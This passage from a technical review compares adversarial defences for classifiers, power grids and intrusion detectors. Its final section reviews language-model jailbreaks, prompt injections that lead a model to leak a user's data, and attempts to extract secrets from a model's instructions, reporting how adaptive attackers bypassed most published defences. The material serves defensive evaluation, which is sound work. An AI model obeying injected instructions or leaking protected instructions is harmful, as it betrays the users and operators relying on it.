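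*RobustBlack* (2024) could serve as a template for a broader test on images. It runs nine transfer attacks and four query attacks against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, using 5,000 images. Running the same attacks against a renewing pool, and counting every search query towards the pool's budget, would be a much better test than the malware results.

The difference in query counts also depends on the attack used. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that the Square attack succeeded against its malware defence 24.3% of the time, with an average of 2,847 queries, and HopSkipJump 18.7% of the time, with an average of 1,923. The paper presents this as a heavy burden on the attacker. However, both attacks come from research on images, and Rashid and Such needed around 100 queries with an attack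 designed for program features. The defences and data differ, so the comparison is rough, but a high query count from an unsuitable attack is poor evidence that a defence is secure.

### Recent tests in other fields

The newer work on power grids and network traffic comes from designers testing their own defences, so it can't settle what the malware comparison left open. The power-grid work is still useful because it includes a kind of movement that classifiers lack. A grid operator estimates the state of the grid, θ, from meter readings *z*. In a simplified model,

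$$z = H\theta + e,$$

where *H* describes the network and *e* is measurement noise. An attacker who knows *H* can add *Hc* to the readings, for any vector *c*. The result is

$$z + Hc = H(\theta + c) + e,$$

so the operator's estimate is wrong by *c*, but the readings fit the model exactly as well as before. The usual check for bad data looks only at the fit and finds nothing. If the operator changes the electrical properties of some lines, *H* becomes *H*′, and false readings based on the old *H* may no longer fit.

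Operators can also use neural networks to detect false readings, but an attacker can try to fool those too. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, used a pool of networks, which detected up to 94.2% of such attacks in simulations. Combining the pool with physical changes to the lines raised the detection rate above 99%. Physical changes alone could work, but they had to be large and made the grid more expensive to run. Changing the lines alters the equation that the attacker relies on, whereas a new pool of malware detectors still has to classify the same programs, usually after training on much the same data.

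*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) tests how a defence's method of choosing among five candidate grid settings affects an attacker who learns from past readings. Detection fell as the attacker collected more readings, most sharply when the defence weighed benefit against cost. It stayed much higher when the defence chose at random. The experiment does not involve an attack on a machine-learning detector, but MTDeep has a similar problem on malware, where choosing the best-scoring option removes the variation meant to confuse the attacker.

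*SAGE* (2025) chooses a defence separately for each input to a network intrusion detector. Its designers knew of no earlier work on dynamic defences for such detectors under adversarial attack. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) alters sensitive traffic features when it detects signs of probing, to mislead the attacker about how the detector works. This defence responds to suspicious behaviour instead of a query count, much as Rashid and Such recommend. However, an attacker who can probe without triggering it would face a detector that stays the same.

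## What each defence costs

Renewing a pool of models can interrupt an attack only if the defender can train, store and check new models quickly enough, and this work never stops. Adversarial training needs a lot of computing once, then adds nothing to each query. Detection needs little computing in most designs, but its false alarms take up people's time. In the table, "estimate" marks a figure calculated from a design, and *n* is the number of models in a pool.

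| Cost | Adversarial training | Detection | Moving-target defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | About 8 times ordinary training with seven attack steps (estimate) | None for comparing queries; some detectors need a second network | 45 minutes for 20 small models on an embedded board (measured) |
| Computing per query | Nothing extra | From a few dozen lookups to 30 runs of the model (estimate) | One run for a random choice, *n* for a vote (estimate) |
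| Memory | One model | 1.6 gigabytes per million stored queries (estimate) | *n* models, plus any pools in reserve |
| Lost clean accuracy or false alarms | 7.6 points for an early CIFAR-10 model, 1.1 for a leading one (measured) | Up to 6% false positives for a recent detector (measured) | About 4% false positives for DeepMTD on road signs (measured) |
| Upkeep | Retraining when the data or the expected attacks change | Reviewing alarms, clearing the store, changing secrets | Making, testing and recording new pools |

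### Adversarial training

Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to get the gradient, and the weight update that follows takes another pair. An update with *s* attack steps therefore needs about *s* + 1 times as much compute as one in ordinary training. That is about eight times as much for Mądry and colleagues, who used seven steps, and about eleven times for Bartoldson and colleagues, who used ten.

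Some variants of adversarial training need less compute. "Free" adversarial training uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, and updates both together. It repeats each batch several times but makes proportionally fewer passes over the data, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary training. The perturbation is always slightly out of date, because the weights have changed since its gradient was computed.

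Another variant takes a single attack step from a random starting point, so each update requires two passes. Accuracy under PGD can suddenly collapse partway through this training while accuracy under the single-step attack still looks good, so the trainer has to keep checking with a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues used small images for most of their training, which saves computation in a different way because halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels to process.

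Adversarial training can use less computing in the long run than a defence that runs several models, because the computing it adds doesn't grow with traffic. Suppose that ordinary training makes 200 passes over 50,000 images, and that a backward pass takes twice as much computing as a forward one. Seven attack steps then add the equivalent of 210 million forward passes. A vote among ten models adds nine forward passes to every query, so it uses more extra computing than adversarial training after about 23 million queries, or 23 days at a million queries a day. Counting the computing needed to train the ten models would shorten that time. For the leading adversarially trained models, which train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, it would be far longer.

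### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

A network can lose clean accuracy because an attacker can easily change some of the evidence that helps it classify ordinary inputs. Suppose one feature of an input indicates the right class 90% of the time, and the attacker can't alter it. The input also has 100 weak features, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the direction of the right class. If these vary independently, their average is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.4 reverses their means, so the average is right only 2.3% of the time.

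| Classifier relies on | Right without attack | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| One strong feature | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Adversarial training moves the model away from the weak features that ordinary training favours and towards the strong one. In this example, no amount of extra training would recover the lost accuracy, because that accuracy came from evidence the attacker can falsify.

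On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy on clean images has shrunk. The undefended network scores 94.78%. Mądry and colleagues' method scores 7.6 points lower and Bartoldson and colleagues' best model 1.1 points lower, while Wu and colleagues' transformer loses nothing. These comparisons understate the newer models' losses, since an undefended network of the same size, trained on the same synthetic images, would probably score above 94.78%.

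Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share *q* of queries is hostile, a model with clean accuracy *C* and robust accuracy *R* has an overall accuracy of

$$(1-q)\,C+q\,R.$$

The undefended network classifies no attacked inputs correctly (*R* = 0). Mądry and colleagues' model has higher overall accuracy than the undefended network only when more than 14.8% of queries are hostile, and Bartoldson and colleagues' model only when more than 1.5% are. Few services face attacks at these rates.

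But this formula weights all mistakes equally. When only 100 queries in a million are hostile, Bartoldson and colleagues' model is still the better choice if a mistake on a hostile query does at least 150 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary query. For Mądry and colleagues' model, the threshold is about 1,700 times. Such a ratio might be reasonable for a malware filter but not for software that sorts holiday photographs.

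### Detection and its false alarms

The amount of computation that detection needs varies widely with the design. Feinman and colleagues' dropout test runs the model about 30 times for each input, and feature squeezing runs it three times. Blacklight computes an image's fingerprint and looks up the 50 hashes in it, without running the model again. With a suitable index, 50 lookups are enough however many queries the system has stored.

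If each hash takes 32 bytes, a fingerprint of 50 hashes takes 1,600 bytes, and the fingerprints of a million queries take 1.6 gigabytes, not counting the index. A million uncompressed photographs of the size used for ImageNet would take about 150 gigabytes. Clearing the store every day keeps it from growing indefinitely but also deletes the record of the previous day's attacks.

The larger cost usually comes from false alarms. Take a service with a million queries a day, of which 100 are hostile. The detector catches 95% of the hostile queries and has a false positive rate of 1%:

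| Queries | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, although the detector is right about 99% of all queries. With a detection rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, the probability that a flagged query is hostile is

$$\frac{tq}{tq+f(1-q)}.$$

A higher detection rate would hardly help here. Catching all 100 hostile queries would add only five true alarms, while the 9,999 false ones would remain. To make half of the alarms real, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 10,500.

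At one minute per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Automatic refusal avoids this work, but users then have some harmless queries refused. Someone who sends 100 harmless queries a day has a 63% chance of at least one refusal each day, if false alarms are independent. Banning accounts after a single alarm would therefore lock out most of the service's regular users within days.

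A second check on the flagged queries can remove many false alarms with little extra computation. If it has the same error rates as the first check and their mistakes are independent, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Lee and colleagues' two-stage detector works this way. Its highest false positive rate, 6%, would still mean about 60,000 refusals a day on this service, though the service's ordinary traffic might look quite different from their test data. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since He and colleagues found that detectors built on different principles often failed together.

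### Running more than one model

A defence that picks a model at random runs only one model per query, however large the pool. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider this efficiency a good reason to keep working on such defences, even though they broke an existing one. Each query takes the same amount of computing only if all the models share an architecture. In a pool like MTDeep's, which mixes different kinds of network, response times might reveal which one answered.

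The defender still has to store every model in the current pool and in any reserve pools. Five Morphence pools contain 50 models. Morphence runs all ten models in the current pool on every query, while HybridMTD stores ten models and runs four of them.

Running the models in parallel rather than one after another saves only a modest amount of time. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, Song and colleagues found that running 20 models in sequence took only 1.25 to 1.45 times as long as running them in parallel. The graphics processor had little spare capacity to share among the models.

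A later version of the work, *DeepMTD* (Song and colleagues, 2021), reduces the cost by stopping early:

1. Pick three of the 20 models at random and run them.
2. If their agreement reaches a set threshold, accept the majority label.
3. Otherwise, add one model at a time until the agreement reaches the threshold.
4. If all 20 have answered and the agreement is still too low, treat the image as adversarial.

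With the strictest threshold, which accepts only unanimous answers, the system used an average of 4.1 models for an ordinary road sign and 13.4 for an adversarial one. This took about 40% as long as running all 20 models in parallel for ordinary signs, and about 130% as long for adversarial ones. At a false positive rate of 4%, stopping early lowered the share of attacks the system withstood by 2.2 percentage points.

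The next table gives the average time per image in milliseconds on the AGX Xavier and on the smaller Jetson Nano, with images in batches of 100. In the last row, the board runs the first three models in its low-power mode and switches to high power only if their predictions differ.

| Board and power mode | No hostile images | Half hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, low | 4.1 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
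| Nano, high | 3.5 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| AGX Xavier, low | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| AGX Xavier, high | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| AGX Xavier, switching | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

These times are short enough for a camera, but the networks are small and the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. An attack also makes the system about three times slower in any fixed power mode. Someone who can measure response times could infer from the delay that the models disagree, much as attackers learn from a detector's refusals.

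In its high-power mode, the AGX Xavier draws 20.3 watts on ordinary images, compared with 6.0 watts for the Nano. It still uses about half as much energy per image, roughly 10 millijoules against 21, because it finishes much sooner. This advantage holds only while the board has images to process, since it also draws more power than the Nano when idle.

On clean inputs, the vote among DeepMTD's copies was slightly more accurate than the factory model on all three datasets, including CIFAR-10, where a single copy was right only about 80% of the time. The drawback is false alarms. On road signs, a 4% false positive rate means asking a person about one harmless sign in 25. At that rate, the system withstood nearly all attacks made on the factory model, assuming the person never errs. On CIFAR-10, treating any disagreement as an attack flagged more than 20% of ordinary images, and requiring only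 60% agreement still flagged 5% to 10%.

A pool with more models, or with models that differ more, catches more attacks, but its models also disagree more often about ordinary images. A defender who increases the pool's variety must therefore accept more false alarms or allow more disagreement before raising an alarm.

Making the models more varied also takes more training time. An attacker who knows the procedure can make their own set of copies and look for examples that fool many of them at once. On road signs, with a false positive rate of about 2%, DeepMTD withstood 98.9% of ordinary attacks but only 72% of these. Training every model from scratch takes longer than retraining copies, but it raised the 72% to 99%, with a false positive rate of 4%.

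### How often a pool can change

A system with one production line makes a new pool every *T*_n seconds. If a query takes *T*_q seconds and traffic never stops, a pool with a query budget of *Q* lasts *Q* · *T*_q seconds. The old pool must last at least as long as it takes to make the next one, so

$$Q\ge\frac{T_n}{T_q}.$$

If each pool takes one hour and each query takes 10 milliseconds, the smallest budget the system can sustain is 360,000 queries. Many attacks on malware detectors need only about 100 queries.

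If *K* pools are ready in advance, Amich and Eshete's condition for Morphence divides this limit by *K*, but only until those pools are used up. Having pools ready helps when a busy hour follows a quiet night.

To raise the average rate of renewal, the defender needs *P* production lines, which lower the limit to

$$Q\ge\frac{T_n}{P\,T_q}.$$

The models in a pool don't depend on one another, so making them in parallel is simple to organise, but it is expensive. With the budget of 1,000 queries used in Morphence's tests, a service would need a new pool every 10 seconds and 360 production lines to supply it. Amich and Eshete made all five pools they needed before the first query, so their experiment doesn't show that a working service could keep up this rate.

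Light traffic helps because it leaves more time between queries to produce new models. A million queries a day is one every 86 milliseconds, so the same production line could sustain a budget of about 41,700 queries per pool. That would use 24 pools a day, or 240 models if each pool holds ten. A service that answers several queries at once has less time between them and needs a larger budget.

A larger pool also takes longer to make. If the system picks a model at random for each query, doubling the number of models doubles the smallest sustainable query budget. If the models run in sequence and vote, the budget stays the same, but only because each query takes twice as long. Production times also vary, because Morphence has to restart any copy that doesn't recover its accuracy, so a prudent defender would set the budget above the minimum.

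As Amich and Eshete write the algorithm, Morphence saves time on adversarial training by generating the adversarial examples for each copy once, before retraining starts, instead of making new ones at every update. They also left the slow C&W attack out of the training on CIFAR-10. Both choices speed up renewal but train the copies less thoroughly than Mądry and colleagues' method would.

Training DeepMTD's 20 models took 45 minutes on the AGX Xavier, with a training set of 34,799 road signs. The device has to store those images, which would take about 107 megabytes uncompressed. A petrol car would have to power the training from its battery while parked, and several such systems could drain it. Training the models in the cloud would avoid this, but an attacker might intercept or alter them on their way to the car.

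*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) removes most of the delay by training a generator network in advance. The generator turns 256 random numbers into the weights of a complete small classifier. On the AGX Xavier, it made 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds. Retraining took about 135 seconds per model with DeepMTD's method and 66 seconds with another that needs only seven examples per class, so the generator is roughly a million times faster per model. Sardino uses a new pool of classifiers for every camera frame, so it has to finish its work within the time of one frame.

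The generated networks were between 94.6% and 96.9% accurate on road signs, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained network. A vote among 100 generated networks was half a percentage point more accurate than the conventional one. However, each network has only two convolutional layers, and the tests don't show whether a generator could produce the much larger networks that are most accurate on ImageNet.

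Sardino also chooses the size of the pool to fit the time available. If the camera takes *x* frames a second, finding the signs in a frame takes *t*_d seconds, and there are *k* signs, each sign gets

$$\frac{1/x-t_d}{k}$$

seconds. At ten frames a second, with 60 milliseconds for finding two signs, each sign gets 20 milliseconds. With four signs it gets only 10, which is just enough to generate 100 classifiers and leaves no time to run them. The system then has to use fewer. Since larger pools resisted attacks better in the tests, a crowded street would get a weaker defence than an empty road.

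### Testing a system whose answers vary

Varying answers also make mistakes harder to find and reproduce. Suppose a system misclassifies a certain file 5% of the time. A developer investigating a complaint needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, whereas one run is enough with a fixed model.

The operator can make mistakes reproducible by recording which model answered each query. This is simple for a permanent pool like MTDeep's, but a renewing system must also keep its expired models. At 100 megabytes per model and 240 models a day, the archive would grow by 24 gigabytes daily. Sardino could store much less, because the 256 random numbers can recreate a classifier as long as the generator stays the same. The operator would have to protect those records, since they would also reveal future pools if the sequence of random numbers were predictable.

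A manufacturer can thoroughly test one factory model before deployment, but nobody can do that for every model if each car generates its own. DeepMTD's accuracy check on ordinary images wouldn't find a copy that was unusually easy to attack, and running a strong attack against every new model would add to *T*_n.

A proper robustness test demands more in expertise than in computing. Tests with the averaged attack had overestimated the robustness of one of the random pairs by about 20 points, and a new attack, ARC, was needed to reveal the error. For each model, ARC checks which of the other classes is easiest to reach, which is slow when there are many classes. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that checking only four classes on CIFAR-100 made the evaluation more than 14 times faster without weakening the attack.

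## Whether the comparison holds for language models

The defences described so far protect classifiers. A language model outputs text instead of a label, so attacks on it have aims other than misclassification. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it. An injection usually harms the user, for example by making the model send their private data to a stranger.

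### No distance limit, and answers that already vary

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a successful jailbreak as

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(T(P)),\,P\big)=\text{true}.$$

Here *P* is the forbidden request, *T*(*P*) is the attacker's rewritten version of it, and *M* is the model. Judge tests whether the answer fulfils *P*. Unlike a change to an image, *T* has no size limit, because a jailbreak can be as long as the attacker likes and look nothing like the original request. Researchers therefore have no standard ε at which to compare defences. Tramèr's theorem about detection and classification doesn't apply either, because it depends on halving a distance.

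An attack's success is also harder to measure. A classifier's wrong label is easy to count, but someone has to decide whether a language model's vague or partly wrong answer fulfils a forbidden request. Evaluators often leave this to another model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that an attack can fool this model too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

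The third difference is randomness. A language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a forbidden answer the next time. An attacker can therefore already gain by trying again against a single fixed model, before a moving-target defence adds more randomness.

Xu and colleagues measured how consistent jailbreaks are. They had each attack produce ten prompts for each of 12 forbidden questions and calculated the standard deviation of the results. It averaged 0.03 for the most consistent attack and 0.44 for the least consistent, close to the maximum of 0.5. Part of this variation came from the attacks, which can write a different prompt each time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of sampling.

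### Three evaluations with different attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using attacks they chose and tuned for each one, with few restrictions on computing. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them under nine configurations, one with no defence. Xu and colleagues ran 13 published attacks against five defences on two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

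| Evaluation | What counted as success | Attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | A forbidden answer or an obeyed injection | Fitted to each defence, both automated and human | Over 90% success against most defences |
| Deep and colleagues, April 2026 | Any leak from the model's instructions | Automated, learning from up to 5,000 attempts | Only configurations with an output filter had no leaks |
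| Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | A forbidden answer | Published attacks, not designed for these defences | From no protection to complete protection, depending on the attack |

The percentages can't be compared between evaluations, and can't always be compared within one, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its original benchmark. The percentages also depend on the model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a safety reminder in the prompt cut the success of one attack by 96% on Llama but by only 16% on Mistral.

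Automated testing is also less reliable for text than for images, where PGD and similar attacks find adversarial examples better than people can. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated attack on text has therefore passed a weaker test than an image classifier that survives AutoAttack.

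None of the three evaluations includes a moving-target defence.

### Training against hostile prompts

Adversarial training for a language model means training it on hostile prompts paired with the answers it should have given, but text has no attack as efficient and reliable as PGD to run at every update. One standard gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a single short string, and gradient attacks on text remain unreliable even with that much computation.

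The trained defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had learned from attacks generated by rules of thumb and weaker searches. One of them, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of injections in a fixed test and 96% under their adaptive attack. They compare this to early work on images, where training on ready-made or weak examples also failed. The defences' poor results are evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weak evidence about what training would achieve if it included a strong attack that needs little compute and generates new examples throughout.

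Circuit Breakers, another of these defences, trains the model's internal representations so that harmful answers break off. Xu and colleagues measure a defence by the share of successful attacks that it prevents,

$$\nu=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

where α is the attack's success rate without the defence and α_d its rate with it. By this measure, Circuit Breakers stopped anywhere from 23% to 100% of successes, depending on the attack and the model. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack had a 100% success rate against it. The two studies used different set-ups, but the gap is in the direction that the history of image defences would suggest.

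Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) notes. These refusals are the nearest equivalent of lost clean accuracy.

A more drastic method, JATMO, starts with a model that has never learned to follow instructions and trains it for a single task. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, trained three such models to summarise product reviews. Injections succeeded 10% to 25% of the time on average, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5 trained on the same data. But these models can't do anything else, and their summaries overlapped less with the reference summaries, scoring 0.29 to 0.43 compared with 0.88 for GPT-3.5. That comparison somewhat favours GPT-3.5, which had written the references. The JATMO models were also small, with at most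 seven billion parameters, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of size.

### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A detector for a language model can read the prompt, the model's internal state or the finished answer. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) tested three prompt classifiers on 15 fixed injections and 20 harmless prompts.

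| Classifier | Injections missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | 4 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Protect AI | 1 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Deepset | 0 of 15 | 6 of 20 |

Protect AI's classifier did well here, but no false alarms in 20 prompts is compatible with a true false positive rate of about 14%. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack got past detectors from both Protect AI and Meta more than 90% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors they tested, was bypassed 71% of the time. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which an operator could hide, but people in the competition also got past the detectors many times. Nasr and colleagues still consider such filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

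Xu and colleagues got their best results with Hidden State Guard, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal representations. They report that it cut the success rates of nine of 11 attacks to almost zero, but prevented only 20% to 49% of the successes of the other two. None of the attacks was designed to fool it. An image detector that used a network's inner layers had also seemed excellent until Carlini and Wagner tested it with a stronger attack.

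Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both prompts and answers. None of the three evaluations included them, so the failure of the simpler prompt classifiers is weak evidence about how well Constitutional Classifiers work.

The most impressive result for detection comes from Deep and colleagues, whose output filter uses ordinary program code to block any answer containing text from the model's hidden instructions. In 15,000 attacks, half of them with other defences also in place, nothing leaked. Five other defences, tested one at a time, all eventually failed. Instructions not to reveal secrets lasted 49 rounds of ten attacks, fixed tags around the user's text lasted 84 rounds, and the longest-lasting defence held for 277.

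That zero is partly a result of how the test was scored. The scoring program counted an answer as a leak if it contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of words from the instructions, and the filter blocked answers on much the same basis. Both would have missed an answer that revealed a secret in different words. The study comes mainly from Swept AI, a company that offers tools for testing such defences, and it recommends them.

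In Deep and colleagues' tests, several weak defences together did much better than each one alone, at least against the attacker they used. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out. This result is less bleak than their conclusion that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke.

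Text matching also works only when the defender knows exactly what text must not appear. This is true of a password but not of harmful advice, which has no fixed wording.

### Changing the model that answers

Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, made an early proposal for moving-target defence with language models. For each prompt, their system works as follows:

1. Send the prompt to eight models.
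2. Score each answer for quality, and subtract a penalty for toxicity.
3. Discard answers below a threshold, including refusals.
4. Return one of the remaining answers at random.

The test used four fixed prompts. The most successful one drew harmful answers from three of the eight models, or 37.5%, while the complete system gave none. But once the filter has removed every harmful answer, the attack's success rate is 0% however the system chooses among the rest. Without the filter, a random choice would still have returned a harmful answer to that prompt 37.5% of the time. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the random choice helped.

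The design also has a weakness that four prompts were unlikely to reveal. Suppose seven models refuse a request and the eighth gives a harmful answer that the toxicity check misses. The system discards the refusals and returns the harmful answer every time, whereas a random draw would return it only one time in eight. Chen and colleagues count refusals as failures because they want helpful answers, but a refusal may be the right response to a truly harmful request.

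A calculation from Xu and colleagues' figures suggests that a plain random draw may have some value. They tested 13 attacks on ten models without added defences. The strongest attack on each model succeeded least often against Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 64%. A different attack was strongest against o1-mini. Applying the approach of MTDeep's game gives the following success rates, in percent.

| Defender's strategy | Strongest attack on o1-mini | Strongest attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Worst case of all 13 attacks |
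|---|---|---|---|
| Always o1-mini | 68.5 | 9.0 | 68.5 |
| Always Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| o1-mini 38%, Gemini 62% | about 43 | about 43 | about 43 |

Mixing the two models lowers the worst case by about 21 percentage points, assuming that the attacker uses only one of the 13 attacks and tries each prompt once. An attacker who retries, or looks for prompts that work on both models, would do better, and results from ARC on images show how large that difference can be. How well prompts transfer also varies greatly by attack. When Xu and colleagues made prompts on one model and tried them on others, the average success rate ranged from 4% for the attack that transferred worst to 43% for the one that transferred best.

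A company that pays for access to a model can't retrain it or read its internal state, but it can usually change the system prompt, the sampling settings or the model it calls. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) proposes moving-target defence for this situation. Varying the sampling settings changes how likely each answer is, but an attacker can still retry.

*SmoothLLM* varies the input instead. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the results to detect an attack. The idea is that a hostile prompt is often more sensitive to such changes than an ordinary one. The paper reports attack success rates below 1% on many models. The defence doesn't depend on a secret, so it is closer to random changes to an image than to a hidden pool of models.

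### A fresh secret for each request

Many applications put markers around a user's text to show the model where it begins and ends. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate them. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) therefore change the prompt's structure between requests, because they think an attacker has to guess the structure to break it. Their system draws the markers at random from a pool of 84 pairs. According to Dorzhiev and Liu, it kept attack success below 2% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the pool is public, and a leaked pair remains valid for later requests.

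Dorzhiev and Liu's version makes new markers every time. The opening one contains the first 24 characters of

$$\text{SHA-256}(\text{"BEGIN:"}\,\|\,\text{time}\,\|\,\text{session}\,\|\,\text{nonce}),$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins pieces of text, and the nonce is a new random value. The closing marker uses "END:" instead. There are 2⁹⁶ possible results, or about 8 × 10²⁸, compared with 84 in the old pool. A reader of the server's logs could still reconstruct a marker from the three inputs, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key to the hash.

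A secret marker that changes with every request works like a new password each time, because an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing it and a leaked marker is useless on the next request. Random sampling is weaker because an attacker can beat it by retrying. In one test, the model repeated its markers every time someone asked for them, whichever system produced them, but only the fresh markers were then useless to the attacker.

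The comparison with a password fails in an important way, though, because an attacker can succeed without knowing the secret. Program code refuses entry if a password is wrong. A marker only indicates which text the model should treat as data, and the model may still follow an instruction inside the markers.

In Dorzhiev and Liu's experiments, the most successful fixed attack worked on Llama-3.3-70B 88% of the time with the old pool of markers and 38% with fresh ones. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash it worked 45% and 38% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. No markers leaked in the Llama runs, and the attack text was the same under both systems, so the improvement can't come from making leaked markers useless. It may come from the look of the new markers, in which case a fixed pair with the same design might have worked as well.

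Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that rely on secrets without changing the model. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the input, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection. Their attack bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An attacker who didn't know about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew the design succeeded 95%. Hiding the design helped a little, but the attacks didn't depend on learning the hidden key or task.

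These results give reason to doubt moving-target defence, but they don't test it. Chen, Paliwal and Yan used only fixed prompts, as did Dorzhiev and Liu. An adaptive test of a moving-target defence for language models may exist, but the main comparisons of 2025 and 2026 don't include one. A fair test would give the attacker the design and many attempts, and compare fresh markers with fixed ones that look the same.

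### The cost of each request

Some of these defences add almost no computing while the model is in service, and others multiply the computing needed for every answer. "Estimate" again marks figures worked out from a design.

| Defence | Extra work for each request |
|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Practically none (measured) |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | Fewer than 50 tokens, or pieces of text (measured) |
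| LlamaGuard or Hidden State Guard | One extra model pass (measured) |
| MELON | A second run of the model (estimate) |
| SmoothLLM | One run per copy of the prompt (estimate) |
| Eight models with a filter | Seven more models, plus scoring (estimate) |
| Random choice of one model | No extra run (estimate) |
| Fresh markers | At most a few milliseconds (measured) |

Circuit Breakers requires additional training, which the developer has to repeat for every new model. If a defence instead picks one model at random to answer, users may notice that the quality of the answers varies.

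The time that fresh markers add is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Dorzhiev and Liu report it as 2.7 microseconds, but their average times, 4.1 milliseconds with fresh markers and 1.4 without, differ by 2.7 milliseconds. Either delay is small compared with the half second or more that a language model typically takes to answer.
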